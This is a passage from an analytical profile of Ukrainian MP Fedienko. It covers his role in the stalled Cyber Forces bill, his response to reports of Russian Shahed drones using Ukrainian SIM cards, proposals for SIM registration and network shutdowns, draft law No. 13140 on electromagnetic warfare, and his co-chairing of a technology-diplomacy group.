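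He then accused an unnamed colleague of using a thousand amendments to block the bill, adding that she was unfortunately absent. "Don't lie, I'm here," Bezuhla answered. UNN's *Bezugla attacked Fedienko during a speech in the Verkhovna Rada, video* reported that she went up to the rostrum and tried to snatch a sheet of paper from his hands. The speaker, Ruslan Stefanchuk, told her to sit down, apologised to Fedienko for her "shameful" behaviour and gave him an extra minute. Fedienko used it to ask all faction leaders to help put the bill on the agenda.

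Bezuhla later apologised for interrupting him but not for opposing the bill. "I am not against the creation of cyber forces," she said in Komersant Ukrainian's *Don't lie*. She objected to setting up another headquarters under the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, during a full-scale war, because she expected it to carry out his "whims". In dev.ua's *MP Bezugla explained why she is against the bill on cyber forces* (2026), she said the bill's attractive name hid an inflated staff. She argued that its specialists would be soldiers, so Syrskyi could order them to hack any website he liked and send them to the infantry if they refused, and she asked how that protected them.

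She didn't identify the provisions she considered harmful, but her concern has some basis. The force would answer directly to the commander-in-chief, as the defence minister confirmed in Militarnyi's *255 MPs Vote in Favor*, and the commander-in-chief could also reward its members. SUD.UA's detailed summary mentions no safeguard against punitive transfers. Her objection to a new headquarters is weaker, because the force already had a command by March without the law. Blocking the bill leaves Syrskyi in charge of the force and denies its members higher pay and clearer status. An amendment restricting transfers would have addressed her complaint more directly, but it isn't clear whether any of the thousand amendments did this.

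By mid-June the committee had prepared a text despite the amendments and recommended that parliament pass the bill in full. The bill still needed a place on the agenda and 226 votes. On 10 November Taran complained that it was still stuck, while a bill to create Space Forces had just passed its first reading with 252 votes. Parliament appears not to have held a second-reading vote on the Cyber Forces bill by early December 2026.

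## Drones, the radio spectrum and AI

Fedienko's subcommittee deals with cybersecurity, government communications and cryptography. In 2025 it took up the problem of Russian drones using Ukrainian mobile networks, and Fedienko submitted a bill on military use of the electromagnetic spectrum. He has said very little in public about AI, although he helps lead a parliamentary group that covers it.

### Ukrainian SIM cards in Russian drones

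Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, long-range one-way attack drones of Iranian design. The first known Shahed with a modem and a Ukrainian SIM card dates from November 2023, according to LIGA's *Ukraine considers restricting mobile Internet in areas targeted by Russian "Shahed" drones*. People examining wreckage have since found hundreds, possibly thousands, of these devices. A modem lets a drone send data to Russia over the local mobile network.

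In 2025 The Economist reported that the latest Shaheds no longer relied on GPS, that AI guided them, and that their operators controlled them through bots (automated accounts) on the messaging app Telegram. Fedienko responded in a Facebook post, quoted in Komersant's *People's deputies against drones* (2025), that Shaheds somehow "live" inside the mobile operators' networks when they fly over Ukraine. He said they could use a plastic, electronic or software-only SIM card and navigate by A-GPS, in which a mobile network helps a receiver find its position. He therefore saw no point in expensive CRPA antennas, which block signals from the direction of a jammer.

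"I don't know if it's true," Fedienko wrote, but if it was, it would explain why Russian operators switch off their own networks during air alerts. The claim about AI came from The Economist, and none of his quoted remarks mentions AI.

The argument about antennas is doubtful even if the rest is right. A-GPS helps a receiver find the satellites faster, but the receiver still has to pick up their signals, and a jammer can drown them out. Russia evidently considered the antennas useful, because it was fitting new ones that had 8 to 12 elements.

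In 112.ua's *Ukrainian SIM cards in 'Shaheds'*, Fedienko went further and said that applications like Telegram could carry commands to a drone's autopilot, turn its engine on or off, and change its route and speed. All of this is technically possible, but he gave no example of a Shahed being steered this way.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a military radio specialist known as "Flash", rejected almost all of The Economist's account. According to Komersant, he said that Shaheds had no AI, still flew by satellite navigation and did not send video over Ukrainian mobile networks. He said each carried a tracker that used a SIM card and a Telegram bot to report its position, speed and altitude, but nobody was steering the drones through that link. He thought electronic warfare (jamming or faking radio signals) had become less effective because of the new antennas.

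Beskrestnov's account is more convincing because he described equipment that Ukrainian specialists had taken apart. But the official response was not entirely consistent. Andrii Kovalenko, who heads a state centre for countering disinformation, also dismissed The Economist's story, but said that some Shaheds had carried cameras and flown under remote control since 2024. So Fedienko was right that the drones were using Ukrainian networks, and probably wrong to suggest that Telegram was a way of steering them at the time.

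### Pressure on the mobile operators

Fedienko also complained that some mobile operators, which he didn't name, were not cooperating with the committee on ways to keep Shaheds off their networks. An earlier meeting had discussed how to locate and block the SIM cards, and another was due. He told 112.ua that if operators ignored its decisions, parliament would consider changing the law without them. Fedienko had himself once represented internet providers in talks with the state. Neither Komersant nor 112.ua published a reply from the operators.

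The subcommittee met at the end of May 2025, with the military, intelligence agencies and operators present. It considered requiring all mobile subscribers, new and existing, to register their identity, and switching off mobile service during air alerts in areas where drones were flying. Accounts of the outcome differ slightly. The dev.ua headline is *Rada subcommittee supports mandatory identification of all mobile subscribers to counter UAVs*, while Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine may start turning off mobile communications during russian shelling*, which relies on the committee's Facebook message, describes a discussion of the pros and cons.

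Registration would have been a large undertaking, because more than 80 per cent of subscribers, or about 25 million SIM cards, were anonymous, according to prm.ua. Beskrestnov called the idea of selling SIM cards by passport nonsense, because Russia could buy a thousand of them in the names of people living in occupied territory. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, detained two residents of Kyiv region whom it accused of buying Ukrainian SIM cards for Russian drones and sending the cards out through the European Union. A passport check wouldn't necessarily stop such buyers, but it would give investigators a name to look into.

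Fedienko was more careful about shutdowns. He told prm.ua that parliament would consider switching off "fragments of the network", such as the internet around a Shahed, if the military said this was necessary. The aim was to make it harder for drones to send video and data, and to "knock them off the route". A shutdown would certainly interrupt a tracker, but it wouldn't knock a drone off its route if Beskrestnov was right that Shaheds navigated by satellite. It would also cut off people who follow air-raid warnings on their phones.

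The meeting produced no binding decision. On 11 June another member of the security committee, Fedir Venislavskyi, said the matter was still under discussion, according to NV's *Ukraine considers blocking mobile networks during air raids* (2025). He thought operators could identify the drones' SIM cards by their unusual activity, which would be much narrower than switching off a district's mobile network.

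Beskrestnov later changed his mind about requiring passports for SIM cards. By then he was advising the Defence Ministry, and Russia had begun dropping small FPV drones, flown by live video, from larger drones and controlling them over Ukrainian LTE networks. In Euromaidan Press' *Painful but this is war*, he suggested requiring a passport to buy a SIM card and limiting how many one person could buy. That would have needed a vote in parliament, so compulsory registration was evidently still not law. The new tactic makes Fedienko's general worry seem better founded than it did in June 2025, because Russia was now using mobile networks to steer drones, though of a different type and apparently not through Telegram.

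### AI in Russian drones since then

Beskrestnov's denial that Shaheds had AI was consistent with other assessments at the time. On the day Komersant published his denial, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described Russia and Ukraine as racing to develop AI drones.

By 2026 Russia was using AI to choose targets. On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had selected its target by itself, according to LB.ua's *«Спинити розвиток вже неможливо»* (2026). In October the deputy commander of Ukraine's Air Force, Yurii Cherevashenko, said that Russia was using AI to recognise targets and plan routes, though the scale was hard to judge. DSnews reported that he based his claim partly on long attacks on Odesa, which had come in waves with very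 short pauses. He thought these would have been extremely difficult to organise without AI. This is an informed guess about planning, and it is much weaker evidence than the analysis of the Molniya wreckage.

The Molniya is a different drone from the Shahed, so this doesn't show that The Economist was right about Shaheds in 2025. It does limit what Fedienko's proposed measures could achieve. Switching off a mobile network can cut a drone's link to its pilot, but a drone that picks its own target may not need that link. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade also flies drones that can work without a pilot and under Russian jamming. They are Bumblebees, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat.

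### What draft law No. 13140 would change

Jamming is also the main practical subject of draft law No. 13140, which Fedienko and other deputies registered on 28 March 2025. He is the first author named in its text. The bill would amend five laws, on defence, the armed forces, national security, mobilisation and electronic communications. It doesn't mention drones or AI.

Ukrainian law already regulates radio frequencies, which it defines as those below 3,000 gigahertz. This excludes infrared, visible light, X-rays and gamma rays, which have higher frequencies. The bill's explanatory note argues that the armed forces need clear legal grounds for "electromagnetic attack", which includes jamming and directed-energy weapons, across the whole electromagnetic spectrum. Petro Yatsuk, an adviser to a university science park who worked on the bill, told the security committee that existing law covered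 only radio frequencies and only defensive action.

The bill would add three definitions to the defence law:

- *Electromagnetic space (spectrum)* is the part of outer space, air, land, water and cyberspace in which electromagnetic waves travel without an artificial waveguide, such as a cable.
- *Electromagnetic warfare* is the set of organisational and technical measures for deterring or repelling armed aggression in that space.
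- *A means of electromagnetic warfare* is any technical device used for the purpose.

Other amendments would use these terms. The defence law treats a blockade of Ukraine's ports, coast or airspace as armed aggression, and the bill would add a blockade of its electromagnetic space. The president could order military operations in that space, as SUD.UA's *Electronic Warfare Units Will Receive New Status and Powers* (2026) explains. The General Staff would organise electromagnetic reconnaissance, attack and protection. Civil servants who work directly on electromagnetic warfare would be exempt from mobilisation.

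The state could also restrict the use of "electromagnetic means" under martial law, whoever owned them. The bill defines these as devices intended to emit or receive electromagnetic waves. Read literally, this covers every lamp and camera, because visible light is an electromagnetic wave. Officials are unlikely to apply it that way, but the power is very broad. Telas, an association of telecom operators, sent 28 pages of comments on the three-page bill.

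The practical need for the bill is harder to establish. The bill's own note acknowledges that the armed forces already have a directorate for electronic and cyber warfare that plans and carries out jamming. As with the Cyber Forces, the work began before the legislation. A clearer legal basis might protect soldiers and help with budgets and procurement, but the note doesn't describe an operation that the present law has prevented.

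### The experts' objections and Fedienko's answer

In its opinion of 5 September 2025, parliament's Main Scientific and Expert Department, which reviews bills for deputies, accepted that Ukraine needed rules for electronic warfare but did not consider a separate "electromagnetic space" justified. Because radio waves cross the borders of Ukraine's land, waters and airspace, the experts doubted that a commander could mark out a combat zone in electromagnetic space or guarantee that it stayed inviolable. They had the same doubt about a provision that would let the armed forces use weapons in peacetime to protect it.

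They also found problems in the bill's wording. It defines electromagnetic space as part of the air, water and other spaces, then lists it beside them as though it were separate. Its term "electromagnetic means" overlaps with terms already in the electronic communications law. The bill also distinguishes electromagnetic warfare from "electromagnetic security", although the two may be the same work in practice, and only people doing electromagnetic warfare would avoid mobilisation.

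Fedienko answered in *Щодо висновку ГНЕУ до ЗП 13140*, a letter to the committee's chair. He called the experts' comments thorough but said they rested on NATO documents more than ten years old. His description of their sources is mostly wrong. The experts did cite a 2014 document, but it was the European Union's. They also cited an EU strategy from 2021 and an American one from March 2022, which the bill's explanatory note had also relied on.

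The authors cited that American strategy to argue that the United States recognises the electromagnetic spectrum as a domain of warfare like land or sea. The experts pointed out that its published summary refers to all domains "and" the electromagnetic spectrum, which suggests that the spectrum is not one of the domains. Fedienko's expert group replied in an annex to his letter with a passage from a 2020 American military manual that calls the spectrum a "maneuver space" and compares it with the physical domains. The passage shows that American forces take the spectrum very seriously, but it doesn't settle whether the spectrum is a domain.

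The group had a better answer about borders. International agreements already limit how strong a radio signal may be at another country's border, and engineers can measure this. The group wrote that the Soviet Union had treated excessive interference with its early-warning radars at Sevastopol and Mukachevo as an act of aggression. A border in the spectrum is therefore possible, but the bill doesn't set such limits or define how much jamming amounts to a blockade, and a commander would need those details before using weapons in peacetime.

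The group explained the overlapping terms by noting that a laser or a night-vision device is not radio equipment, and that an aircraft's heat flares interfere with a missile but not with any radio. That is a fair reason for broader terms. The group was less persuasive about the exemption from mobilisation, saying only that the Defence Ministry and the security service work together with practically no difficulty.

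Fedienko's former colleagues on the digital committee had raised a different objection in May 2025. They argued that rules on combat belonged in defence legislation. The electronic communications law implements an EU directive, and they feared that adding terms unknown in EU law could harm the assessment of Ukraine's progress towards membership. They also noted that the government could already restrict radio equipment under martial law without a new act. Yatsuk later answered that civilian EU documents naturally lag behind military thinking, but if so, that is also a reason to put the military terms in a different law.

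### The security committee's vote

The bill reached the security committee on 5 June 2026, more than fourteen months after it was registered. Fedienko told members that radio waves were "only a drop in the sea" of the spectrum and that no legislation covered the rest. The General Staff supported a first reading on condition that the authors addressed its comments from April 2025, including those on the definitions. The Ministry of Defence had also agreed to the bill with reservations and proposed its own definition of electromagnetic space.

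Committee member Iryna Friz asked which countries had put the concept into law. Fedienko cited American strategies, but Roman Kostenko reminded him that the committee was passing a law, not a government strategy. Yatsuk eventually confirmed that France was the only country he could name with such a law. He also told members that fibre-optic lines carry electromagnetic waves and belong in a single regulated space, although the bill's definition excludes signals that travel through a cable.

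All 13 voting members then supported the bill. When Fedienko acknowledged that the scientists' terms might have been hard to follow, Kostenko replied that "we simply trust you", according to the committee's transcript. The reply shows Fedienko's high standing among his colleagues, but it also makes the vote weak evidence that they had resolved the experts' objections. Fedienko promised a simpler presentation for other deputies and said a working group would consider every proposal before second reading.

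He also told the committee that the bill was probably for the future. But in the annex, his expert group had defended bringing the law into force the day after publication because "the war does not wait". The committee recommended that parliament pass the bill at first reading and chose Fedienko to present it, but the full chamber still had to vote.

### Technological diplomacy and the AI bill

In January 2026 Fedienko became one of three co-chairs of the Platform of Technological Diplomacy of Ukraine, with Pavlo Frolov and Serhii Taruta. The group has 16 deputies from different factions. It covers technological and cyber diplomacy, AI and cloud services, according to dev.ua's *The Verkhovna Rada has created an association that will regulate AI, cyberweapons*. The headline overstates the group's powers, because a cross-party association can propose and persuade but can't regulate.

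Frolov said Ukraine's wartime experience gave it a chance to influence international rules that protect democracies, while attracting investment in technology and defence. The group planned to join the Global Trusted Tech Network, a coalition of governments and technology institutions that opposes "digital authoritarianism". The Krach Institute in the United States coordinates the network. dev.ua did not quote Fedienko, so these aims are better evidence of Frolov's views than of Fedienko's. It is unclear what the group has produced since.

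The digital committee is formally responsible for AI. Parliament added the subject to the committee's remit by 287 votes, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Rada decides to deal with AI*. The resolution, No. 12350, is numbered immediately after the Cyber Forces bill, which deputies registered in December 2024, so the vote came at least two years after Fedienko left the committee.

A working group on Ukraine's first AI bill held its first meeting in June 2026, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). The group of more than 100 deputies, officials and outside experts discussed the bill's concept and structure and the preparation of a future AI regulator. In March, the European Commission had made alignment with EU rules on AI a condition of accession, and a national programme adopted in April called for a separate AI law. SUD.UA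 does not list the group's members, so it is unclear whether Fedienko is one of them.

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If Ukraine copies that exemption, its AI law will leave out weapons that choose their own targets. Rules for such weapons would more naturally come from the security committee, so Fedienko's opinion of them matters even though he has no formal role in AI policy.

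Fedienko seems to have made no widely reported statement on autonomous weapons, the risks of AI, how to regulate it, or drone production, so his views on these subjects are not known. His remarks about Shaheds in 2025 concerned mobile networks. In July 2026 he told 24 Kanal that he had not supported the dismissal of defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, previously minister of digital transformation, and would welcome his return to the post. That does not show that he shares Fedorov's views on AI.
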